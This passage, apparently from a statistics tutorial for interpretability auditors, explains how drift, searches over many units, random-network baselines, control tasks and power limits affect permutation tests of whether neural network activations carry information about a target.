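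This dependence is real in the pooled data. When one series is on, the moment is more likely to come from the first half, when the other is on more often. The dependence comes from how both series change over time, not from any link between them. If one series rises while the other falls, they are also dependent, but both are on together only 5% of the time. A free shuffle spreads the values of one series evenly over the recording, so its shuffled copies and the other series are on together 9% of the time.

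Udny Yule called the phenomenon "nonsense correlation" in 1926. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) retells his example, an apparent correlation between mortality and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Economists call a version of the phenomenon spurious regression, from work by Clive Granger and Paul Newbold in 1974.

When examples depend on one another, adding more of them does not prevent false positives. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, ran an ordinary permutation test at the 5% level on pairs of unrelated walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. They used distance correlation, which, like mutual information, is zero in the population only when two variables are independent. The test gave false positives for 94% of pairs with 100 steps, and for all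 300 pairs at both 500 and 2,000 steps. When they tested the individual steps instead, which are independent over time, the rate was about 5%.

They also prove that the false-positive rate tends to 100% as the walks get longer. Their test statistic is the squared distance covariance, the numerator of distance correlation before scaling. Averaged over all shuffles, it equals

(mean distance within series 1 × mean distance within series 2) / (n − 1)

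where n is the number of time points. Once the walks are rescaled to a common size, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the real statistic settles at a positive value that differs from pair to pair. The p-value is at most the first divided by the second, so it goes to zero.

Neuroscientists have met this problem in brain recordings, the closest precedent for recordings from networks. According to The Transmitter, Guido Meijer reported in 2021, as a satirical demonstration, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. A more serious case concerns "action-value" neurons, whose firing is supposed to represent how much reward an animal expects from an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied a standard test to simulated neurons. It correctly identified 42% of the genuine action-value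 neurons, but it also misclassified 42% of neurons whose firing rates were random walks, when about 10% would be expected by chance. Using action values from an unrelated simulation, the test also picked out 36% of neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then compared each neuron with the action values of its own session and with those of other sessions, which kept the slow changes in both series intact. About 10% of the random-walk neurons now passed the test, the rate expected by chance, as did 29% of the neurons that did represent action values. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the share of neurons classified as representing action values fell from 32% to 3.6%.

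### Learners that had never met

In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Nikolaos Papadopoulos and Konstantinos Psannis measured the same failure on artificial agents. Their statistic was transfer entropy, which researchers use to claim that one part of a system influences another over time. For agents A and B it is

TE(A→B) = I(B's next action; A's current action | B's current action)

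This is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much A's present action helps to predict B's next action once B's present action is known. A positive value does not establish causation, despite the arrow.

Papadopoulos and Psannis used two games with two possible actions each: a social dilemma about contributing to a public good, and a coordination race in which the payoff depends on how many agents arrive together. The agents were Q-learners, which estimate from experience how much reward each action brings. Their probability of choosing at random started at 1 and decayed to a floor of 0.02 at round 7,823 of 12,000. Papadopoulos and Psannis paired agents from separate runs after the runs had ended, so neither agent in a pair could have influenced the other. They formed 20 ordered pairs for each of 100 random seeds, or 2,000 pairs per game, and tested each pair with 200 shuffles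 and a 5% threshold.

With all 12,000 rounds, the test reported influence in 100.00% of pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game. Without the first 8,000 rounds, the rates fell to 3.05% and 11.8%. The social dilemma rate is below 5% because the agents took one of their actions in only about 1% of the late rounds. Independent random series with the same action frequencies gave a rate of 2.65%.

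The smaller number of rounds does not explain the improvement, because an early window of the same length, 4,000 rounds, gave 99.5% false positives in the social dilemma and 99.0% in the coordination game.

A size threshold would not have solved the problem either. In a sample of 400 unconnected pairs from the social dilemma, the median false positive was 0.012 bits, within the range of the genuine links between agents that played together. A cutoff high enough to remove every false positive in the sample would also have discarded 21.7% of the genuine links.

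Further experiments traced most of the false positives to the decay in each agent's probability of choosing at random. The false-positive rate stayed at 100% when this probability decayed at a different speed for each agent, so the agents do not have to change in step. Keeping the probability at its minimum from the first round cut the false-positive rate to 23.5%. The remaining false positives probably came from learning itself, which also changes how often an agent takes each action. Plain mutual information failed in the same way as transfer entropy, on all 400 pairs. The clearest evidence comes from random on-or-off series with no agents. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs when the probability of "on" fell from 0.50 to 0.021, but only 5.8% of pairs when that probability stayed constant at the same average.

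### Remedies for drift

A popular alternative to shuffling is the circular shift, which moves one series along in time and wraps the end around to the beginning. This preserves the order within each series, but the test can still fail when the series drift. Papadopoulos and Psannis found that it gave false positives for 100% of pairs in the social dilemma and 98.2% in the coordination game. In the two-half example above, after shifting one series by a quarter of the recording, the rate at which both are on is 9%, the same as after a free shuffle.

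They recommend dividing the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffling one agent's actions only within each block. The shuffled copies then drift as the real data do. In the two-half example, both series are on together about 13% of the time after shuffling within each half, so the real value is no longer unusual. This is the within-group shuffling from the previous section, with training time as Z. On all 12,000 rounds, it gave false positive rates of 5.25% and 5.50%.

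Papadopoulos and Psannis also tried adding the time block to the variables that transfer entropy conditions on, again shuffling within blocks. Their comparison includes another version of the social dilemma with four learners in each run, as in the coordination game. Each run of the original version had one learner and an opponent that never contributed.

| False-positive rate | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
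|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out early training | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffling within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Conditioning on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

No remedy brought the false-positive rate down to 5% in the social dilemma with four learners. Papadopoulos and Psannis do not know exactly why, but learners that keep adapting to one another may never settle. After the first 8,000 rounds, a standard test classified 95.7% of the one-learner series as stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour had stopped changing, but only 43.7% of the four-learner series. This is a reason to check the false-positive rate on data resembling the audit's own, since a remedy that works in one setting may not be enough in a similar one.

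A test that never reports a link would also have a low false-positive rate, so Papadopoulos and Psannis injected links of known strength. They took unconnected pairs from the one-learner social dilemma and, with a fixed probability in each round, replaced one agent's action with the other's previous action. The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which each method reported a link.

| Probability of copying | Free shuffle, all rounds | Leaving out early training | Conditioning on the block | Shuffling within blocks |
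|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no link) | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The free shuffle gives the same result whether or not a link exists, so a positive from it is not evidence of a link. Shuffling within blocks found the most weak links. In the coordination game, with a copying probability of 0.04, it detected 89.0% of links, while conditioning on the block detected 61.0%. The comparison with leaving out early training is uneven, because that method uses only a third of the rounds, and the agents' actions vary little in those rounds.

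The ranking of the two methods reversed when the influence was slow. Papadopoulos and Psannis added agents that ignored their observations and gradually changed their rate of cooperation over the run. These agents could influence the learners they played with. Leaving out early training detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, compared with 43.2% for shuffling within blocks. Shuffling within blocks preserves slow changes in both series, so any dependence that consists of slow changes becomes part of the null distribution. An auditor testing whether a feature and an ability emerge together over months of training would have the same difficulty.

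Blocks must also be short enough that the series drifts little within each one. With 4 blocks the false-positive rate was 78%, with 8 it was 16.5%, and with 16 to 256 it stayed between 2% and 5.5%. When the researchers made artificial series change fast enough to drift within a block, the rate with 32 blocks rose from 6.5% to 31.75%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already found a similar failure in neuroscience, where a published method that permuted spike counts within the blocks of a learning task still classified unrelated neurons as action-value neurons.

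### Choosing the unit to shuffle

Every permutation procedure builds in assumptions about the null hypothesis, as *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out, though people often describe permutation tests as free of assumptions. An auditor makes those assumptions when choosing which units of data to swap. The unit should be large enough that, if T and Y were unrelated, swapping two units would leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments* (2014) applies the same condition to brain scans, allowing only shuffles that keep each block of correlated measurements together.

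For the data that auditors usually have, this leads to the following choices:

- If the target is constant within a prompt, shuffle it among prompts. If it is constant within a template, for instance because every prompt from that template is a harmful request, shuffle it among templates.
- If the target varies among the prompts of a template, shuffle within templates. This holds the template fixed as a conditioning variable.
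- If the prompts come in matched pairs, one with the property and one without, swap the labels within pairs at random.
- If the data are whole episodes or training runs, keep every series in its original order and pair the T series of one run with the Y series of another.
- If there is only one run and the drift is slow, shuffle within blocks of time, and check that the result does not depend on the number of blocks.

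Harris calls the fourth choice session permutation. In simulations of drifting neurons, it gave no excess false positives, while other methods, including circular shifts, detrending and cross-validation, gave false-positive rates of up to 100%. Cross-validation probably fails for the same reason as splitting prompts between training and test sets, because each held-out time point has close neighbours in the training data. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a related method that estimates transfer entropy across many runs at the same round and shuffles which run supplies the source. It gave 1 false positive in 30 tests in one game and 2 in 30 in the other, but these are too few tests to compare it with the less demanding remedies.

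Shuffling is unnecessary if the auditor generated one of the variables at random. Suppose a program decides at random when to switch a model between two sets of instructions during a long episode. The auditor can rerun the program many times and compare the real activations with each new schedule. Harris calls this the pseudosession method and found that it and session permutation were the most dependable. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses it for the side on which a stimulus appears, which does not depend on the animal. The paper uses different null distributions for variables that do depend on the animal, such as its choices and how fast it turns a wheel.

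For a single run with no random assignment, Harris suggests a linear shift. The auditor compares the middle part of one series with the simultaneous part of the other, then with the parts that start 1 to 19 steps earlier or later. If the simultaneous part fits better than all 38 shifted ones, the auditor rejects independence. The false-positive rate is at most 5% if the shifted series is stationary. In Harris's simulations it was just under 3%. Unlike a circular shift, a linear shift never joins the end of a series to its beginning. Activations recorded during training would seldom be stationary, but those from a fixed model in a long, repetitive episode might be.

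Whichever unit the auditor chooses, the whole procedure is worth testing on data with the same structure but no dependence between the representation and the target. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* does this with simulated neurons whose firing is correlated from one trial to the next about as strongly as in the real recordings. In an audit, pairing activations with answers from unrelated prompts or runs would serve the same purpose.

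### When few units remain

Permuting larger units leaves fewer possible arrangements. Three yes prompts and three no prompts allow only 20, and each ties with the arrangement that swaps the yes and no labels, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20 = 0.10, however many positions the auditor records. Four prompts of each kind give a minimum of 2/70 = 0.029. For whole runs, Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings. Four sessions allow only 24 pairings, so the minimum would be 0.042, which is of little use when testing more than one feature.

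The test also loses power, as a later section explains. It is better to collect more units than to return to the 2,000 token positions for the sake of a smaller p-value. More units are often easy to collect for a language model. Recording one position from each of 2,000 unrelated prompts takes more computation than recording 100 positions from each of 20, but it gives 2,000 independent examples instead of the equivalent of 119.

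Checkpoints are harder to handle because each new independent unit requires another training run. With a single run, an auditor can compare features and abilities over time only by making an assumption about the drift. Papadopoulos and Psannis consider the problem unsolved when there is only one run and the source of the drift is unknown.

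## Searching over layers and units, and comparing with random networks

The tests so far assume that the auditor has already chosen a representation. Often, though, an auditor suspects that a network carries information about the target but doesn't know where, and so tests every unit. A language model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 candidates. If none of them carries information about Y, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about 6,550.

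### What chance produces in a large search

Suppose each of the 131,072 units is on for half of the 200 prompts in the running example and is unrelated to the answer and to the other units. The table shows how often chance alone produces a given split, in either direction.

| Split | Estimate (bits) | One particular unit reaches it | At least one of 131,072 units reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–35 | 0.066 | 1 in 27,000 | 99% |
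| 66–34 | 0.075 | 1 in 101,000 | 73% |
| 67–33 | 0.085 | 1 in 402,000 | 28% |
| 68–32 | 0.096 | 1 in 1.7 million | 7% |
| 69–31 | 0.107 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1.6% |

Among 131,072 unrelated features, about five on average reach the 65–35 split of the running example. The split is therefore no evidence if the auditor searched all of them and picked the best, although it would be strong evidence for a feature chosen beforehand.

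The last column is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole search. The Bonferroni correction keeps it to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/131,072 = 0.00000038. This works however the units are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. But B shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so the auditor would need more than 2.6 million shuffles per unit, or about 340 billion estimates in all, which is hardly practical. Bonferroni is practical for a search over 32 layers with one probe each, which needs only 639 shuffles per layer.

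The auditor can also shorten the list before testing, for instance by dropping units that are active on fewer than 5% of prompts. The tests stay valid as long as the rule for dropping units doesn't use the target.

### The maximum-statistic test

A permutation test can correct for the search with far fewer shuffles if it compares every unit with the largest value that chance produces anywhere in the network. Westfall and Young set out this approach in a 1993 book on multiple testing. It works as follows:

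1. Compute the statistic for every unit on the real data.
2. Shuffle the answers once, and use the same shuffled answers for every unit.
3. Recompute the statistic for every unit, and keep only the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B of these maxima.
5. For each unit, report

p = (1 + number of maxima at or above the unit's real value) / (1 + B)

With 999 shuffles, this takes about 131 million estimates instead of 340 billion. The auditor can report every unit with a p-value of at most 0.05, and the probability that the list contains any false positive is at most 5%. The same steps work for the conditional question if the shuffling is done within each topic.

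If no unit is related to Y, the proof for a single test applies, because the largest value in the network is also a statistic fixed in advance. If some units are related to Y, the maximum over all units is at least as high as the maximum over the unrelated ones, so the related units can only make it harder for an unrelated unit to pass. This argument requires the unrelated units to be jointly independent of Y. They are not if, for example, the model outputs yes whenever exactly one of two units is on. Each unit alone may then be unrelated to the answer, but the pair determines it. In that case, the maximum-statistic test loses its strict guarantee, but Bonferroni remains valid.

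Using one shuffle for all units preserves the correlations among them, which gives the test more power than Bonferroni. Suppose the 131,072 units consist of 1,311 distinct signals, each with about 100 identical copies. Bonferroni still requires a 69–31 split, but the maximum-statistic test requires only 65–35, because duplicating a signal doesn't change the maximum. An auditor who shuffles T instead must move each prompt's whole set of activations together, or the correlations are lost.

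The statistics also need to be on a common scale. An unrelated unit whose values are sorted into 50 bins averages 0.22 bits on 200 prompts. If the search mixes such units with on-or-off units, the maximum will always come from the binned ones, and an on-or-off unit at 0.066 bits can never pass the test. One solution is to subtract each unit's average and divide by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. The auditor should compute the average and standard deviation over the real and shuffled values together, so that they are all scaled in the same way.

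### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Avoiding even one false positive is a strict standard for an exploratory search. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the more lenient standard of limiting the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported units. Their procedure keeps this rate at or below q. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/M, and reports the first k units.

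For example, suppose 1,000 of the 131,072 units are related to Y strongly enough for any reasonable test to find them. A plain 5% test reports these 1,000 along with about 6,500 others, so 87% of its reports are false. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with q = 0.05 reports about 1,050 units, of which about 50 are false. Its p-value threshold is about 0.0004, and a permutation test needs about 2,500 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

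The guarantee covers the list as a whole, so an auditor who looks only at the 20 reported units in layer 12 cannot conclude that at most one of them is false. The false positives may cluster in that layer. The procedure also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a certain sense. A version that allows any relation divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which is about 12.4 here. Because the rate is an average over repeated audits, a network with many near-copies of the same signal may produce no false positives in most audits and hundreds in a few.

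False-discovery control seems better when the auditor is collecting candidates for further experiments, because following up a few false ones wastes little work. The maximum-statistic test is safer for a claim about a particular unit, such as "this neuron carries information about patients' ethnicity".

### Testing what the search selected

An auditor may want to report a single layer, or the best of several kinds of probe. If 32 layers were unrelated to Y and independent of one another, the best of them would pass an uncorrected 5% test 81% of the time. The rate is lower in real networks, where neighbouring layers resemble each other, but still well above 5%.

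The auditor can correct for choosing the best layer by repeating that choice inside every shuffle. For each shuffled set of answers, the auditor trains a separate probe on each of the 32 layers and keeps the best score. With 999 shuffles, this requires about 32,000 probes.

No correction is needed if the auditor searches on one set of prompts, fixes the layer and the probe, and then runs a single test on another set. However long the search was, it did not use the new answers. The new prompts must be independent of the old ones in the sense of the previous section, so other prompts from the same templates may not qualify.

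Fresh data also give a fairer estimate of the mutual information. The best of 131,072 unrelated units typically shows a 66–34 split, or 0.075 bits. On 200 new prompts, the same unit would average 0.0036 bits, which is the ordinary bias of the estimate. The search also overestimates a unit that really is related to Y, though by less, because it tends to select units whose scores are high partly by chance. Repeating the search within every shuffle corrects the p-value but leaves the reported mutual information too high.

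With few prompts, splitting the data can leave too few to find the right unit. If the auditor searches all the units on a first half of 100 prompts, a true 65–35 feature lies about 3 standard deviations from the chance average, while the best of the unrelated units usually lies more than 4 away. The search will therefore almost always select the wrong unit, and the second half of the data will correctly show that this unit is unrelated. With 2,000 prompts divided equally, the true feature lies about 9.5 standard deviations away and is easy to find.

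### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found locations in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of locations tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has a similar problem with deeper causes.

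In their demonstration, they ran an untrained BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each sentence's token vectors. Several principal components, the directions in which the averaged vectors vary most, were correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

These two findings need different explanations. Vectors from 300 sentences have at most 299 principal components, and if we test all of them at the 5% level, about 15 will be significant by chance. The correlations could therefore be false positives like those in the original dead salmon study, which a correction for multiple testing would remove.

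The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a network with random weights still turns the same word in the same context into the same vector every time. Words related to sentiment, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", therefore affect the average, which then carries information about sentiment. A permutation test that shuffles the labels would correctly reject independence here, and more sentences would only make the p-value smaller. But this wouldn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, because nobody had trained it.

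### Testing against randomised networks

To test that stronger claim, Méloux and colleagues propose replacing the shuffled labels with randomised networks, an idea that they trace to early work on probing. The auditor keeps the inputs, the labels and the architecture, draws new random weights, and repeats the entire analysis, including the training of the probe. After B such networks, the p-value is

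p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + B)

This is the formula used for shuffled labels, and it is valid for the same reason. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's score would come from the same distribution as the random networks' scores and would be equally likely to have any rank among them.

Suppose a probe on the trained network classifies 80% of 1,000 held-out reviews correctly. With shuffled labels, accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the real result is 19 standard deviations above chance. If probes on random networks average 72% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the real result is only 4 standard deviations above their average. A probe can then get 22 of the 30 points above chance without the network being trained.

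As the number of reviews grows, the spread of the shuffled scores shrinks towards zero, so any dependence eventually becomes significant. The scores of random networks still vary however many reviews there are, because some sets of random weights produce higher scores than others.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. In the paper's first version, each comparison used 20 random networks:

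- For sentiment, they trained linear probes on 1,000 IMDb sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.
- For parts of speech, all the layers looked informative when compared with guessing. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much smaller margins.
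- For geography, they predicted the coordinates of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. They kept its trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone already predicted location far better than chance, but the final layers of the trained model were still about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

The negative result for sentiment is weak evidence. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level if even one random network matches the trained one. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks. The maximum-statistic approach would also help here, because it can test all 12 layers together with as few as 20 random networks. The auditor standardises the scores layer by layer and takes the highest from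 each random network.

Méloux and colleagues write that no dead-salmon artifact can remain when the randomisation covers all the weights. That is slightly too strong, since a network with random weights would pass a test at the 5% level up to 5% of the time. They also call the test a very low bar, because beating a random network does not show that an explanation of the trained network is correct.

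A positive result could also come from the scale of the weights rather than their pattern. Training changes both, and a difference in scale alone might make the activations easier or harder for a probe to read. The random weights should therefore have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each layer, as they do in the study of random transformers described next.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

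Many of the features that auditors test come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct an activation vector from a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers commonly judge these features by automatic interpretability scores. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of it, and a model then uses the explanation to pick out the tokens that activate the feature. The more accurately the model picks them out, the more interpretable the feature is supposed to be.

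Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. For some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained embeddings or randomising those too. Another version was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model pure noise, so a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

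For the largest model tested, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores were near chance. A feature can evidently get a good explanation as long as each word has a consistent vector, even if the network has learned nothing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work found that the scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

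Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, regardless of depth. The interpretability score does not reflect this difference because an explanation such as "active on the word *refund*" is easy to write and to check.

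A feature with a neat explanation and a significant p-value may thus be little more than a word detector. If the target is whether a prompt concerns a refund, such a feature carries information about it. A conditional test with the word's presence as Z can show whether the feature adds anything beyond the word. Unlike the comparison with random networks, this test does not require training new autoencoders, which would take a lot of compute to repeat even 20 times.

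### Control tasks

A high probing score can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep that tag for every occurrence of the word. They then train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and remembering what tag each one has. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

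selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Ordinary shuffling would miss this kind of memorising. If "bank" occurs 50 times and the auditor shuffles tags across individual occurrences, "bank" gets different tags in different places, so the probe has no rule to memorise. A control task gives all 50 occurrences the same tag, and a probe that learns it from the training data will also get the held-out occurrences right. A control task in effect randomises by word instead of by occurrence, much like the randomisation by prompt in the previous section.

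Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes were not selective on ELMo, the language model from the conditional probing experiments. Probes on the second contextual layer were substantially more selective than probes on the first, so the first layer's slight advantage in part-of-speech tagging may arise because individual words are easier to recognise from that layer.

Selectivity favours simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most powerful probe available. The two recommendations serve different purposes. A powerful probe that memorises words still extracts real information about the tags, because words and tags are related. Low selectivity is a problem only for someone who wants to show that the representation encodes more than the identity of the word.

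### Choosing the comparison to fit the claim

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly initialised network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder might capture this computation faithfully. The information in a random network comes from the input and is as real as the information in a trained one. If both networks give every prompt its own distinct vector, the two sets of vectors have the same true mutual information with any label. Comparing whole vectors can then show only a difference in how easily a given probe can predict the label from them.

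Méloux and colleagues list three ways to construct a null: randomising the weights, rotating the representation at random, and shuffling the labels. A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units and preserves every distance between examples. A linear probe can undo the rotation, so its score stays the same and the p-value is 1. A rotation is therefore useful only when the statistic concerns individual units. The table lists these three methods with the other comparisons.

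| Comparison | What stays the same | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | T and Y are related |
| Labels shuffled within Z | Also the link between Y and Z | T and Y are related beyond Z |
| Control task | Also one label per word | The probe does more than memorise words |
| All weights randomised | Architecture and inputs | Training made Y easier to read |
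| Weights randomised except embeddings | Also the learned word vectors | Training of the later layers made Y easier to read |
| Random rotation | Distances between examples | Y is tied to single units more than to arbitrary directions |

An auditor who is concerned that stored activations leak patients' diagnoses should test this by shuffling the labels. Even if a random network revealed the diagnoses just as well, the patients' privacy would still be at risk. Someone who claims that a model has learned to represent diagnoses needs to compare it with random networks.

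The hiring model from the first section, whose developers tried to remove all information about sex, is a harder case. If the input includes applicants' names, a probe may recover sex even from a random network with the same architecture. A model that had learned nothing about sex would then still fail a test with shuffled labels. The developers probably can't remove all information about sex from the full activation vector of such a model. They could make sex no easier to read than in an untrained network, and an auditor could check this.

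## What a near-zero result shows

If an audit of the hiring model for information about sex gives a large p-value, that alone is not evidence of independence, because a test with no chance of detecting a dependence would also give one. For example, a permutation test at the 5% level on three yes prompts and three no prompts can never detect a dependence, even if the feature determines the answer. A null result is informative only if the test would probably have detected a dependence large enough to matter.

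### What the test could have detected

The probability that a test detects a dependence of a given size is its power. For a table of counts, the auditor can calculate it from the plug-in estimate multiplied by 2n ln 2, which *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) identifies as the G statistic, a standard measure of dependence in such tables. Under independence, G has roughly the chi-squared distribution behind the earlier bias formula. If the true mutual information is I bits, G follows roughly a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which lies further to the right the larger this number is:

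λ = 2n ln 2 × I

For an on-or-off feature and a yes-or-no answer, G behaves like the square of a normal variable with mean √λ and standard deviation 1. A 5% test reports a dependence when that variable is more than 1.96 from zero. This happens 80% of the time if the mean is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so λ has to be 2.80² = 7.85. The smallest dependence that the test detects with 80% power is therefore

I = 7.85 / (2n ln 2) = 5.66/n bits

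The table assumes that the feature is on for half the prompts and that half the answers are yes.

| Prompts | Smallest mutual information detected with 80% power | Split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 bits | 70–30 |
| 200 | 0.028 bits | 60–40 |
| 2,000 | 0.0028 bits | 53–47 |
| 20,000 | 0.0003 bits | 51–49 |

Ties make the permutation test slightly weaker than this approximation. With 200 prompts, it detects a true 60–40 split about 79% of the time but a true 55–45 split only about 26% of the time.

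Finer tables reduce the test's power because large estimates arise more often by chance. If the auditor sorts the feature into 50 bins, the smallest dependence that 200 prompts can detect rises from 0.028 to about 0.11 bits. Conditioning also reduces power. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for information measures, gives the null distribution of transfer entropy, a conditional mutual information. The distribution's degrees of freedom are proportional to the number of values of the conditioning variable. With 200 prompts, the smallest detectable conditional mutual information is 0.035 bits for two topics and about 0.06 bits for ten.

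Testing many units also makes a null result for any one of them weaker evidence that it carries no information. After a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 units, a unit needs a true split of about 71–29 to have an 80% chance of detection with 200 prompts. A unit with a 60–40 split has only about a 1% chance, so dozens of such units could exist even if none was significant after correction.

The auditor should base the power calculation on the smallest dependence that would matter, rather than the dependence observed in the data. A dependence that matters can be very small in bits. Suppose a feature that marks sex divides a million job applications into equal halves, and the model recommends an interview for 51% of one half and 49% of the other. The mutual information between the feature and the recommendation is only 0.0003 bits, but the model recommends interviews for 10,000 more applicants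 in the first half.

### Testing against a margin

Adequate power makes a null result informative, but the auditor can also use an equivalence test to check directly whether the dependence is small. The null hypothesis of this test is that the dependence is at least as large as a stated margin, so rejecting it is evidence that T and Y are close to independent.

*New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) develops such tests for tables of counts. One test computes the ratio p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y)) for each cell, which is 1 under independence, and defines the distance d as the root mean square of the ratios' differences from 1. In a 2×2 table with equally common categories and a 60–40 split in each row, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so d is 0.2. When the categories of each variable are equally common, a small d corresponds to about d²/(2 ln 2) bits of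 mutual information.

At the 5% level, the large-sample version of the test declares approximate independence if

d + 1.645 × (standard error of d) ≤ margin

Suppose 52 of 100 answers are yes with the feature on and 48 of 100 with it off. The ordinary permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.67, which doesn't show how large a dependence could still exist. The distance between the two yes rates is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the smallest margin the auditor can claim is 0.156, equivalent to a 58–42 split or 0.018 bits. If the auditor had set the margin at a 55–45 split, the audit would have shown neither that a dependence exists nor that it is small enough to ignore, and only testing more prompts could settle the question.

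Ostrovski calculated the smallest margin that the tests can establish 90% of the time when the variables are independent. For a table with two rows and four columns, this margin in the bootstrap version, which obtains its critical value by simulation, is 0.27 (about 0.053 bits) with 200 examples, 0.12 (about 0.011 bits) with 1,000 and 0.038 (about 0.001 bits) with 10,000.

A medical example in the same paper shows how easy it is to choose the wrong margin. Among 217 patients taking a blood-pressure drug, the smallest margin at which the bootstrap test finds the outcome independent of gender is 0.21. Ostrovski accepts the two as approximately independent "given the small sample size". This seems mistaken, because a small sample can explain a failure to establish a narrow margin but doesn't make a wide one acceptable. The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the data, based on the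 harm that a dependence of that size could do.

These tests are also less reliable when one category is rare. In simulations with a nominal error rate of 5%, the bootstrap test based on ratios wrongly declared approximate independence up to 13% of the time. Ostrovski attributes such high rates to tables with an expected cell probability close to zero. Many features of language models are active on only a few prompts in a thousand, so their tables would also have cell probabilities near zero.

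### Confidence intervals for a few categories

A confidence interval gives the same information without requiring a margin. When T and Y are clearly dependent, the plug-in estimate is roughly normally distributed. Its standard error is the standard deviation of log₂[p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y))] across examples, divided by √n. In the running example this is 0.426/√200 = 0.030 bits, which gives a 95% interval of 0.066 ± 0.059 bits.

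That formula breaks down near zero, where an auditor with a null result needs it most. Marinescu and Balcau (2025), in *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence*, show that the error is approximately a normal term plus a combination of chi-squared terms, and that the normal term vanishes when the variables are independent. An interval built on the normal term alone is then far too narrow. Its upper 95% limit for the 52–48 table is 0.008 bits, less than half the 0.018 bits from the equivalence test. For an exact 50–50 table its width is zero, even though 200 prompts can't prove independence. For continuous variables, *Estimation and Confidence Intervals for Mutual Information* (2024) finds that intervals become less reliable when the data are far from normal.

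Guaranteed intervals exist when both variables have finitely many values. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, construct one that holds for any distribution and any sample size. They first limit how far the observed table can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − α, the absolute differences between the two, summed over all cells, come to at most

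ε = √[(2/n) ln((2^(RC) − 2)/α)]

for a table with R rows and C columns. They then calculate the largest change in mutual information that a shift of this size could cause. For a two-by-two table with 200 examples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.24 and the possible change is 1.8 bits, so the interval covers everything from zero to the maximum of one bit. With 20,000 examples, it is still the estimate plus or minus 0.30 bits.

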